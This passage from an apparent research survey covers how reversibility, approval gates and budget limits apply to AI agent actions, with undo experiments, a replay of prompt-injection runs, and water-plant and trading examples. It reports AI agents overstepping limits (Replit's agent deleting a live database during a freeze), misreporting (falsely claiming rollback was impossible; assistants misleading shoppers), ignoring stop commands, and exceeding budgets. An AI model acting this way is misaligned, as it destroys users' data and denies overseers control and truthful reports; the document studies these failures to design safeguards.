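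The registry's labels are drafts that its makers wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence about how the tools work. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Most ratings matched at the extremes, with 28 of 34 in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. But of the 31 tools the registry labelled restorable, Sufi rated only 1 restorable, 15 compensable, 10 hard to recover and 5 irreversible. This disagreement is serious because restorable actions are the only ones with real effects that the suggested policy lets an agent take without asking or having a budget.

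Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether notifying other people counts. When an agent edits a shared task, for example, the software may automatically email everyone who follows it. Under the registry's rules, incidental notifications don't count, and only the agent's ability to restore the task matters. A reviewer who counts the emails will give the same edit a higher class. Other differences concerned who can undo the change. A change is restorable if the agent can undo it itself, and hard to recover if it needs an administrator. Reviewers can also disagree about whether to allow for a possible failure.

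The match of 50.7% does not measure the registry's accuracy, because the study had no independent source of correct answers. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after seeing what an AI proposed. At least one proposal was wrong, because it put a browser search tool in R0 and overlooked an option that lets the tool write to a file. The sample also included every restorable and compensable tool, though these are rare in the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%, but that figure would still depend on the same reviewer. Waghmare and Sufi planned a test with three people but have not carried it out.

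### When restoring the old state destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly, by making changes, undoing them and comparing the result with the original. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and, in some cases, a colleague edited it afterwards. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the saved copy regardless of later edits. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a merge, which compares versions of the file and tries to remove only the agent's change.

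| After the agent's edit | Saved copy | Saved copy, if nothing else has changed | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

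The same thing happened in Git. Going back one version normally undoes an agent's most recent save. If a colleague has saved a version since then, the same command removes the colleague's version from the history and leaves the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stays on the disk. In SQLite, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that compared the two states would have counted the undo as a success.

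Other recoveries were almost complete. When Waghmare and Sufi undid a save that had joined two lines of work, Git restored the files but not its markers for the unfinished merge. Deleting one kind of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. A change to existing records was committed as soon as the tool finished, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi could still reverse it with values they had saved beforehand, which means even an action in R4 can be restorable with preparation.

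Whether an action counts as reversible can depend on details that can't be inferred from a tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a more elaborate editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general use.

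Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* similarly warns designers of cloud software that other users may change the same data before somebody undoes a step, so restoring the old values could overwrite their changes.

An alternative is to aim for the state the world would have reached if the action had never happened. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call a recovery *sound* if it achieves this. In one of their examples, customers have reserved 95 of a flight's 100 seats, and the airline has already turned away 10 requests. Somebody reserves the last 5 seats by mistake. The airline then refuses another customer who asks for 3, and afterwards the mistaken booking is cancelled.

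| Outcome | Seats reserved | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Put back a copy from before the mistake | 95 | 10 |
| Cancel the mistaken booking | 95 | 11 |
| The mistake never happened | 98 | 10 |

Restoring the saved copy would erase the record of the refusal, while cancelling keeps it, but the customer has no seat either way. Korth and colleagues consider the cancellation acceptable even though it isn't sound. They prove that compensation is sound if its steps and everyone else's later steps give the same result in either order. An airline can add 3 reservations and remove 5 in either order when a flight has plenty of empty seats, but on a nearly full flight the order determines who gets a seat.

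An authorizer who wants assurance about recovery therefore has to choose a baseline, as with the measures of side effects. The starting state is easier to check, because it can be recorded. The state that would have existed without the mistake is closer to what people usually want, but nobody can observe it.

### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also examined how a gate based on their classes would have treated agent runs that other researchers had recorded. They used 2,158 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from AgentDojo and τ²-bench. In 949 of them, the agent read material containing an attacker's instruction.

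The gate requires a person's approval before any action in R2 or above. It also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate assigns R4 to every action that could send information out, unless the destination is on an allowlist. Waghmare and Sufi compared the gate with a simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing.

The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and 29 of these successes could be tied to a particular action. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, and the read/write rule would have paused 18 of them. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run in both cases.

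All 11 of the additional actions depended on how the gate treats visits to web pages. An agent can send stolen data to whoever runs a site by putting it in the address it requests, even though opening a page looks like reading. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate's result fell to 18 of 29, the same as the simpler rule's.

The 29 of 29 figure counts pauses, not prevented attacks. A pause prevents an attack only if the person who receives the request refuses it, and the replay involved no such people. A recording also continues the same way after a pause, whereas a real agent might try something else, as some blocked agents did in Ray's tests. The 29 cases also exclude 18 successful attacks for which the researchers couldn't identify the action responsible.

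The gate would also have required approval often. Only 119 of 770 ordinary tasks that the agent had completed successfully would have gone through without it.

### What an agent reports about recovery

An action can be reversible even if the agent that took it says otherwise. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that the rollback function would not work. In a post that the AI Incident Database quotes, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. The rollback did work.

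Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" the answer. The company responded by making the agent search Replit's documentation for such questions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced a separation between development and live databases, improvements to the rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In this case the agent overstated the damage. Believing its account could have led an owner to give up on the data or spend weeks rebuilding it. For an authorizer, the opposite error is more dangerous. If an agent is wrong that a backup exists, it will describe a deletion as reversible, and a person relying on that description may approve it. Reversibility can be checked only with evidence from outside the agent, such as a backup that someone has already restored in a test. *Task-State Governance* applies this idea to its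 interface, which uses the log of completed actions to determine what a rollback can restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse.

A successful rollback can also undo work the user wants to keep. The Stack quotes a description of a rollback that reverts the entire development environment, including the user's own edits. A user who kept working for a day before discovering a deletion could therefore lose that day's work by recovering the database.

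### Disclosure, lost time and growing dependence

Disclosure by definition fails the requirement about outsiders, but it isn't always clear who counts as an outsider. The engineers can still change the new dose back with no lasting effect if a colleague at the utility notices it on a screen, but not if the AI sends the figure to a newspaper. Many cases are in between, such as when a contractor receives automatic alerts. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between deliberate disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rollback product for AI agents, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own control are also harder to undo.

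Nobody can restore lost time, so Zhai and colleagues leave it out of their model, and the time an agent has already used doesn't affect the decision about how far to roll back. Some exclusion like this is necessary, because no action would be reversible if the state included the time. But the lost time can matter more than anything the rollback restores. A hospital that recovers its patient records after two days has all its data back, but its doctors have treated people without those records for two days. If the water AI spends five of the six available days on a plan that the engineers then cancel, the pump returns to 2.0 milligrams, but only one day is left.

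An action's class can also change over time. If a system keeps old versions for only 30 days, a deletion that could be undone on Monday may be irreversible a month later, so the class needs an expiry date.

The longer a change stays in place, the more other people build on it. Gray describes a proposed database that would record every dependence, so that a correction could reach each result based on the original error. Graham Wood, a researcher at the University of Newcastle, showed that this dependency information grows exponentially. For example, if every result feeds into two new ones, the tenth round alone contains 1,024 results to correct.

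Databases can prevent this by not letting anyone read a change until it is final. Korth and colleagues point out that this is unreasonable for long jobs, because everyone else has to wait. The city can't hold back the water for three weeks while the engineers decide whether to keep the new dose. In the meantime, the kidney clinic may adjust its filters to the extra chlorine. Returning to 2.0 milligrams would then be another change that the clinic has to prepare for, and the engineers would need to assess it as a new action.

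### The dose and the water

The chlorine proposal has several effects, and the engineers can recover from some of them better than others.

| Effect | Can the utility restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|
| Pump setting | Yes, from the value in the control log |
| Treated water still in the plant's storage tank | Probably, by draining and refilling the tank |
| Water already in the pipes | Partly, by flushing them, if nobody has used it |
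| Mineral crust inside old pipes | Perhaps slowly, but nobody has a full record of its earlier condition |
| Water that people have drunk | No |

As with relative reachability, whether the action is reversible depends on what the description covers. The pump setting alone could be restored, but changing it is useful only because that changes the water, which is meant for people outside the utility. The worst effect determines the class, so the proposal belongs in R4.

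Every dose has irreversible effects, including the present one, so the engineers can't use reversibility to choose between keeping the dose and changing it. A rule against irreversible actions would block the change and leave in place a dose whose effects are just as irreversible.

They can learn more from working out how long each effect remains recoverable. Suppose treated water spends four hours in the storage tank before it enters the network. If the engineers find a mistake within that time, they can turn the pump down and drain the tank before anyone drinks the water. If the mistake takes a week to show, the plant will already have sent out nearly 700 million litres.

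## What reversibility is worth when nobody can judge the result

The storage tank gives the engineers four hours to act on a mistaken dose, but someone has to discover the mistake first. People usually argue that an authorizer can approve a reversible action without understanding it, because a bad result can be undone. This assumes that someone will recognize the bad result in time, that they will be able to act, and that undoing will still work. These are separate assumptions, and an authorizer who couldn't judge the action beforehand has particular reason to doubt the first.

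### Testing the premises

*Parallax* (2026) describes a security design in which an AI agent's system saves its state before any destructive step. The system can restore that state if the action is "subsequently determined to be harmful" through a user's review, a monitoring alert or later analysis. This works well for a deleted file, because its owner will probably notice it is gone. But engineers who couldn't assess a dose on Monday still won't be able to a week later, unless something has happened that they know how to interpret.

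*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do after it has harmed a computer system. In the opening example, an agent installs a software update from the vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate, so every step looks safe, but the computer ends up helping to attack other machines. Li and colleagues assume that a classifier correctly labels each state of the system as harmful or safe, which lets them study recovery separately from detection. That is a reasonable way to divide the research, but the engineers at the plant have no such classifier.

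Timing is easier to check. The *detection time*, from a harmful action until someone recognizes the harm and stops it, has to be shorter than the period in which the action can be undone. Residents might complain about the taste within a day, but by then the water has left the tank. Lead from disturbed pipes might not show up in samples for weeks.

The person who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. A resident who tastes chlorine cannot turn down the pump, and an engineer who can turn it down still has to choose a remedy. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans. In 130 cases, two people judged the same pair of plans, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two engineers might similarly agree that a dose was too high but disagree about whether to cut it at once, lower it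 gradually to protect the pipes, or flush the network.

On the last premise, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises describing an undo's consequences as well as its command, since reverting a file doesn't retract a software release that contains it. The paper also recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. This helps when reviewers can learn something by looking longer, but the two engineers could study the forecast all week and still be unable to evaluate it.

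The utility can test most of these premises with a drill. Someone announces a pretend overdose, and the staff measure how long it takes to find a person with authority, turn down the pump and drain the tank. But the drill can't test whether anybody would recognize a real overdose, because the staff already know about the pretend one from the announcement.

### How likely recognition has to be

Suppose an action has an equal chance of gaining 10 and losing 20, while refusing it gains and loses nothing. If the result is bad, someone recognizes this with probability $q$ and undoes the action. The total loss is then 2, including any harm done before the undo. The expected value of approving is

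$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12\bigl[q(-2)+(1-q)(-20)\bigr]=-5+9q.$$

Approval is better than refusal only if $q$ exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Approval is worth 4 on average if someone always recognizes a bad result, and −5 if nobody ever does, which is the same as if the action were irreversible.

The calculation assumes that nobody mistakes a good result for a bad one. If people do so with probability $f$ and then undo the action, again losing 2, the expected value becomes $-5+9q-6f$. People who can't tell good results from bad ones will call both bad equally often, so $q=f$ and the value is $-5+3q$. Even if they undo everything, they lose 2 on average. In this example, refusing is therefore better for them, even though undoing always works and loses little.

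Reversibility makes a large difference when people can recognize bad results. If they recognize every bad result and raise no false alarms, approval is worthwhile when the chance of a good result is above one in six. If they can't recognize bad results at all, the chance has to be above two in three. An authorizer who thinks the chance is between these two figures could reasonably approve the action in the first case and refuse it in the second.

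### The value of keeping options open

Economists worked out a similar connection between reversibility and information while studying the loss of forests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between keeping a redwood forest for recreation and opening it to logging. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests.

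A planner could estimate the average benefit of each option and choose the higher one. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. They overlook that if they keep the forest, they can still fell it after learning more, whereas they can't bring back a forest they have felled. The *quasi-option value* is the benefit of being able to use what they learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in two periods. If $K$ is the later benefit of keeping the forest and $F$ the later benefit of felling it, the value is

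$$E\bigl[\max(K,F)\bigr]-\max\bigl(E[K],E[F]\bigr).$$

In the first term, the planner chooses after learning $K$ and $F$, while in the second, the planner chooses knowing only their averages. The difference is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the extra information.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of genetic information in its species, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and felling it later is worth 140 in either case. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely. A planner who has to decide today whether to fell it later would keep it permanently, for an average of 190. A planner who can first find out how valuable it is gets 320 half the time and 140 the other half, for an average of 230. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40. If the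 planner has only a probability $q$ of finding out, the value falls to $40q$, and if nobody will find out, it is zero.

The 40 applies only if the planner keeps the forest for now, so it doesn't show that keeping the forest is better than felling it today. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this measure from another, common in investment research, that captures the net value of preservation when people expect to learn.

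When an authorizer approves a reversible action, the option to go back is valuable for the same reason. But the planner can study the forest while leaving it untouched, whereas approving the dose changes what people drink. The engineers could also wait before approving anything. If water takes two days to reach the far end of the network, they can put off the decision until about Thursday. By then, river temperatures and chlorine readings will show whether the forecast is on track. That gives waiting some value, but those three days of readings won't help them decide how much exposure to by-products is acceptable.

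After Thursday, they would learn more by waiting but could no longer prevent the shortage. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more beneficial, and that delay can also make them miss their chance to act.

### Merits that become plain and merits that stay opaque

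Some merits are hard to predict but easy to check afterwards. The engineers can't confirm in advance the AI's prediction that 2.6 milligrams will keep enough chlorine in the water at the farthest tap, but they can measure the chlorine there on Saturday. Even afterwards, though, they won't be able to tell whether the higher dose prevented an outbreak. And if somebody develops cancer in twenty years, no doctor will be able to trace it to three weeks of exposure to by-products.

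Economists similarly distinguish *experience goods* from *credence goods*. Customers can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, once they have had it. They may be unable to judge a credence good, such as a medical treatment, even afterwards, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that sellers of credence goods can exploit knowledge their customers lack. Customer satisfaction in these markets is therefore weak evidence that the service was good.

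An experiment with AI shopping assistants shows how much judging results afterwards can help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger model played the shoppers and rated the advice. The researchers separately scored each outcome as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a required feature, and up to 1 if it was suitable, depending on the price.

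When the simulated shoppers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but pushed the purchase score below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted, when neither did. When the shoppers saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before rating the advice, training raised both satisfaction and the purchase score, even if they learned only part of the outcome. In a separate study, human participants also got better results from assistants trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

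A shopper can see afterwards whether a television has 8K resolution, so this evidence concerns merits that people can eventually judge. Liang and colleagues also prove that judging simulated outcomes can reduce misalignment even if the simulation comes from the AI's own model of the world, because the AI's advice no longer influences the predicted outcome. That removes a reason to mislead the evaluator, but the simulation will still repeat any error in the AI's model.

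Some merits can be judged only across many cases. A patient can't tell whether a drug worked, but researchers can compare thousands of patients who took it with thousands who didn't. A group of water utilities could compare doses similarly if they made enough comparable decisions and could tolerate some bad ones.

### Low-stakes decisions

If no single decision matters much, people could let an AI make many decisions and correct it as results come in. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described precisely when this might work. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

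The formal goal is for the AI's total utility over many decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions. The latency $k$ is the number of steps before the AI can use what it has learned, so training on everything up to decision $t$ finishes in time for decision $t+k$. The term $\rho$ is the largest difference any one choice can make to expected utility, assuming the AI acts as an aligned system would in every later decision. The $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

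Because the bound grows with the square root of $T$, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as $T$ grows. If $\rho$ is 1, $k$ is 7 and the constant is 1, the total shortfall over 10,000 decisions is at most 700, or 0.07 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 7,000, or 0.007 per decision. The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

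Reversibility helps keep $\rho$ small, because the imagined aligned system would undo a bad action later. But that system would have to recognize that the action was bad, which the real overseers may be unable to do.

Christiano's argument for the bound also starts by assuming a perfect objective, a training signal that scores every decision correctly. He accepts that nobody can supply one, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that produce no feedback for years. He aims more modestly for the AI to do as well in expectation as an aligned system would, given what people know. The low-stakes condition also rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources.

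A further assumption is that training works well enough. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this kind for gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, but only for convex problems, in which it can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects a similar result if training can easily find an aligned model, but doesn't have a proof.

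Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre. This setup limits what the AI can do between corrections. The safety case still depends on human judgements, or simulations of them, that reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues also assume the AI is not extremely superhuman, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their safety case would not cover the choice of a chlorine dose.

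Christiano warns that even a low-stakes situation can be very dangerous. Safeguards might force any large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, but if people can't understand what the AI is doing, things could still get steadily worse. At the plant, the AI might adjust water pressure, cleaning schedules and sensor settings every day. The staff could reverse any one of these changes, but they would have no reason to if they never recognized a bad one. A cap on accumulated change would limit how far the network could drift, but the staff still wouldn't know which changes to undo.

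Retraining might not help either. If the staff reward whatever looks good to them, the AI may get better at satisfying them while its decisions get worse, as happened with the shopping assistants that simulated customers rated too early.

### When refusing is irreversible

The worked example has so far given refusal a value of zero, but refusing can also do lasting harm. If refusing loses 3 on average, approval is better once $q$ exceeds 2/9, rather than 5/9. If refusing loses more than 5, approval is better even if nobody would ever recognize a bad result. At the plant, however, the loss from refusing depends largely on the forecast that the engineers can't evaluate.

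The same problem arises in environmental policy, where the precautionary principle tells governments not to wait for full scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, supports a version of this principle based on the value of keeping options open, but notes that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A country trying to burn less fossil fuel may build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks, and companies can't recover what they spend on pollution controls that prove unnecessary. Waiting to learn more makes sense only if the delay does little harm.

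Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution as giving something up to preserve the status quo while new information arrives. But the river will keep warming even if the engineers leave the pump settings unchanged. Reversibility also depends on how people describe an action, as Sunstein notes, so an authorizer could make either approval or refusal look like the cautious choice by describing only one of them in detail.

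Even the expectation of learning more doesn't always favour caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a substance that people enjoy using now but that may prove toxic as it accumulates. They compare two societies that differ only in how much they will learn about the risk before deciding how much to use later. The society that expects to learn more can adapt better, so it has less reason for caution now. But its later use will also vary more with what it discovers, which is a reason to use less now.

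The outcome depends on the society's attitude to risk. If $v$ is the utility people get from consumption, economists measure *absolute risk aversion* as $A=-v''/v'$ and *absolute prudence*, the tendency to save against future risk, as $P=-v'''/v''$. Gollier and colleagues show that better information justifies using less now only if $P$ is at least $2A$. For a standard family of utility functions, this means the coefficient of relative risk aversion must be at most 1, and published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

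In one of their simulations, with a coefficient of 0.5, improving the expected information cut early use from 10 to 4. Early use fell below 2 when people were also unable to remove the substance later. With a coefficient of 2 and removal still possible, better information increased early use. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the common intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility has a "weak economic basis", because effects other than irreversibility also matter. So the engineers can't decide whether to act now or wait just from knowing that more data will arrive.

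An urgent warning makes the choice harder to avoid. Suppose the AI reports that sewage may be entering a water main and proposes closing the valves to one district. The engineers can't evaluate the warning, and a laboratory test for bacteria takes a day. They can easily reopen the valves after closing them, or close them later if they refuse now. But people will drink contaminated water if the engineers refuse and the warning is right, and the hydrants will be dry if they close the valves and a fire breaks out.

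Suppose also that a day of contaminated water would do 100 units of harm and a day without water would do 4. Closing the valves is then better if the warning has more than a 4% chance of being right. The city can debate the two harm figures before any emergency. Laboratory results from earlier warnings can help it estimate the chance, as long as enough of those warnings were similar to the new one.

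In this case, the engineers can reasonably approve an action they can't judge, because they can use the test result the next day to decide whether to reopen the valves. Without a test, they wouldn't know when to reopen them, and after 25 days the closure would have done as much harm as the day of contamination it was supposed to prevent.

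## Size limits, rate limits and harm that accumulates

People who can't tell whether an AI's decisions are good can still limit the harm those decisions do. A size limit caps the loss from one action. A size limit and a rate limit together cap the total damage, as long as somebody eventually notices a problem and stops the AI. People can calculate that maximum without judging any of the decisions.

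### The basic bound

Let $L$ be the most that one action can lose, $r$ the number of actions the gate allows in an hour, and $T$ the detection time in hours. The AI can take at most $rT$ actions before somebody stops it. If it takes $n$ actions and action $i$ loses $\ell_i$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\;\le\;nL\;\le\;L\times r\times T.$$

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The gate blocks any payment over $10,000 and allows six payments an hour, and the staff need eight hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The company can lose at most $480,000, whether the agent is confused, badly designed or under an attacker's control. But if the company runs 50 such agents, each with its own limits, it could lose up to $24 million.

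The wording of the hourly limit matters a little. If the count restarts on the hour, a fault that begins at 9:59 and lasts eight hours spans parts of nine clock hours, so the agent can make 54 payments and lose $540,000. A limit of six payments in any 60 minutes avoids this.

The company chooses the size and rate limits, but the detection time depends on how quickly people recognize a fault. If the agent works around the clock and people take 30 days to recognize the fault, the same limits allow a loss of $43.2 million. If they never recognize it, the loss has no ceiling. The company could instead give the agent a total budget that doesn't refill, so that it stops after paying out $480,000 however long the fault goes unnoticed. Somebody would then have to decide whether to renew the budget, with little to base the decision on if they can't judge the payments so far.

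### What the bound assumes

A $10,000 payment can't lose much more than $10,000, but few actions have such a clear maximum loss. At the water plant, a gate can cap the kilograms of chlorine, but the harm depends on what the chlorine does in the pipes and to the people who drink it. The maximum also has to hold regardless of what the AI has already done. If a plant has five pumps and needs three, switching off the first two does no harm, but switching off a third cuts the supply.

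People sometimes cap the wrong quantity by accident. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three AI agents a task and allowed each team 20 commands in total. In the first version of the experiment, the gate meant to enforce this limit checked an internal ledger instead of the commands. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands, and the gate made no difference.

The count can also be wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which AI agents overspent, often because an agent kept retrying a failed step. Some of the software had no spending cap. In other cases, an agent shared its budget among several helpers, and each could check the balance before the others had recorded their spending. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 trials, but they never did when only one helper could use the counter at a time. Khan searched specifically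 for overruns, so the catalogue shows that they recur in many projects but not how common they are.

A spending cap also has to rely on estimates, because the price of a call to an AI model is known only afterwards. Khan's default estimates set aside four to six times the actual cost, which is safe but ties up money. They don't cover models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning of unpredictable length.

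Finally, the bound holds only if the agent stops when told to. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she shut down the process by hand. The detection time runs until that shutdown, not her first command.

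### Two percent a day

Suppose the city lets the AI raise the chlorine dose by up to 2% a day without approval. From 2.0 milligrams per litre, the first rise is only 0.04 milligrams, and few engineers would object to it. But each rise starts from the previous day's dose. After 30 days the dose could reach

$$2.0\times1.02^{30}\approx3.62,$$

which is 81% higher than at the start. Without a separate maximum, it would pass 3.0 milligrams on day 21.

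The result depends on what the utility compares each new dose with:

| Limit on increases | Highest dose after 6 days | Highest dose after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% per change, any number of changes | No limit | No limit |
| 2% per day | 2.25 | 3.62 |
| 10% above the original 2.0, in total | 2.20 | 2.20 |

With only a limit per change, the AI could reach 26 milligrams in a single afternoon by making 130 small changes. The daily limit prevents that, but it also blocks the proposed rise to 2.6, which may be needed within six days. It still allows a slow climb to 3.62 that nobody has proposed, though it gives the staff time to notice. Only the limit relative to a fixed starting point stops this drift.

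However, a starting point that is suitable in March may be unsuitable in August, when the river is warmer. If the utility resets it each month to the current dose, the dose can drift again, and twelve monthly rises of 10% would more than triple it. It is probably better to combine a daily limit with a maximum that only the city can change, after a proper review.

Requiring approval for every rise wouldn't solve the problem if the engineers only compare today's dose with yesterday's. After a month they would have approved thirty rises of 2% without ever approving the total rise of 81%. Huang makes the same point about agents in general, writing that a record might contain 47 approvals and no information about where they lead. Huang describes one remedy from software development, which is to have people approve the intended end state before the work starts. This would catch the drift at the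 plant because somebody would have to write down 3.62, though the engineers still couldn't say whether that dose was wise.

Splitting an action can even make it more harmful. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks, describes such a case at Citigroup's London trading firm. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it into two parts that fitted under the limit. Citigroup bought 2 million shares through one part before the market closed, but did not complete the other part or the matching sale.

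The purchase pushed up the share price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had blocked a large, legitimate transaction whose two halves would have cancelled out. The smaller order that passed did more damage because nothing offset it.

### Separate budgets and shared ones

If the 50 payment agents make mistakes independently, the company is unlikely to lose $24 million, because they would rarely all go wrong on the same day. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents whose decisions were not independent because they responded to the same news. Each could place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate, and the company was willing to put $250,000 at risk in a day. Then a supplier's prices jumped, which gave every agent a good reason to buy at once.

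Every order was within its agent's own limits, but the company exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs. On average, it had 2.4 times the intended amount at risk. Under the same total limit, 10 agents stayed within it, 200 reached 9.7 times the limit, and 1,000 reached 48 times.

Mohammadi then gave the agents a shared account. Before each order, software outside the agents estimated how much money the company might be unable to recover, and blocked the order if it would bring the total above $250,000. No run exceeded this limit, regardless of the number of agents. An alternative was to halt all the agents once actual losses reached $250,000. Losses then ended at 1.03 times the limit if the software received loss data instantly, but at 2.2 times if the data was delayed by the length of the buying rush.

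The shared account also blocked many legitimate orders. It allowed all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of those during it, and later orders had to wait until the budget refilled. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but up to a third of runs then exceeded the original total. Refilling the budget also lets an attacker spread a theft over several periods. In a test with three periods, 72% of such an attack got through.

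The account depended on good estimates of what the company could recover. When the software set them at half the correct value, 32% of runs went over budget. When the price jump also made money harder to recover, 59% did. The company could avoid estimating by capping the face value of orders, but then a refundable order would use up as much budget as a non-refundable one. On a mix of both kinds, the account allowed 1.8 times as much business as the cap.

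Telling agents how much of a shared budget remains is not enough. In a later version of Heng's experiment, the gate and the researchers counted the same commands, and each arrangement had five runs:

| Arrangement | Runs over the 20-command limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Gate that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two of the agents | 0 of 5 |

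The agents that could see the count used fewer commands, with a median of 29 instead of 70, but each still had its own reasons to run one more. Enforcing the limit didn't reduce how much of the task the teams completed, although five runs are too few to say much.

Separate budgets are therefore safe if they add up to no more than the total. The company could keep its ceiling at $480,000 by giving each of the 50 agents $9,600 for the eight hours. A busy agent might then run out while others had money left. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10% to 15% as a reserve and adding an agent's unspent money to it when the agent finishes.

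Agents built on the same model are especially likely to go wrong together. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends tracking their combined total, because one update from the model's supplier could change how they all behave. Mohammadi also examined recorded runs from AgentDojo in which agents with different tasks read the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action. If the city used one AI at ten plants, a forecasting fault could raise the dose at all ten.

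### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers in the United States have had to apply limits like these since 2011. The Market Access Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset total amounts of credit or capital for each customer and for the broker itself. It also requires controls against duplicate orders and orders with the wrong size or price. The broker can run all these checks without deciding whether a trade is a good idea.

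Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, broke the rule on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, traces the loss to a software update that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop when a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

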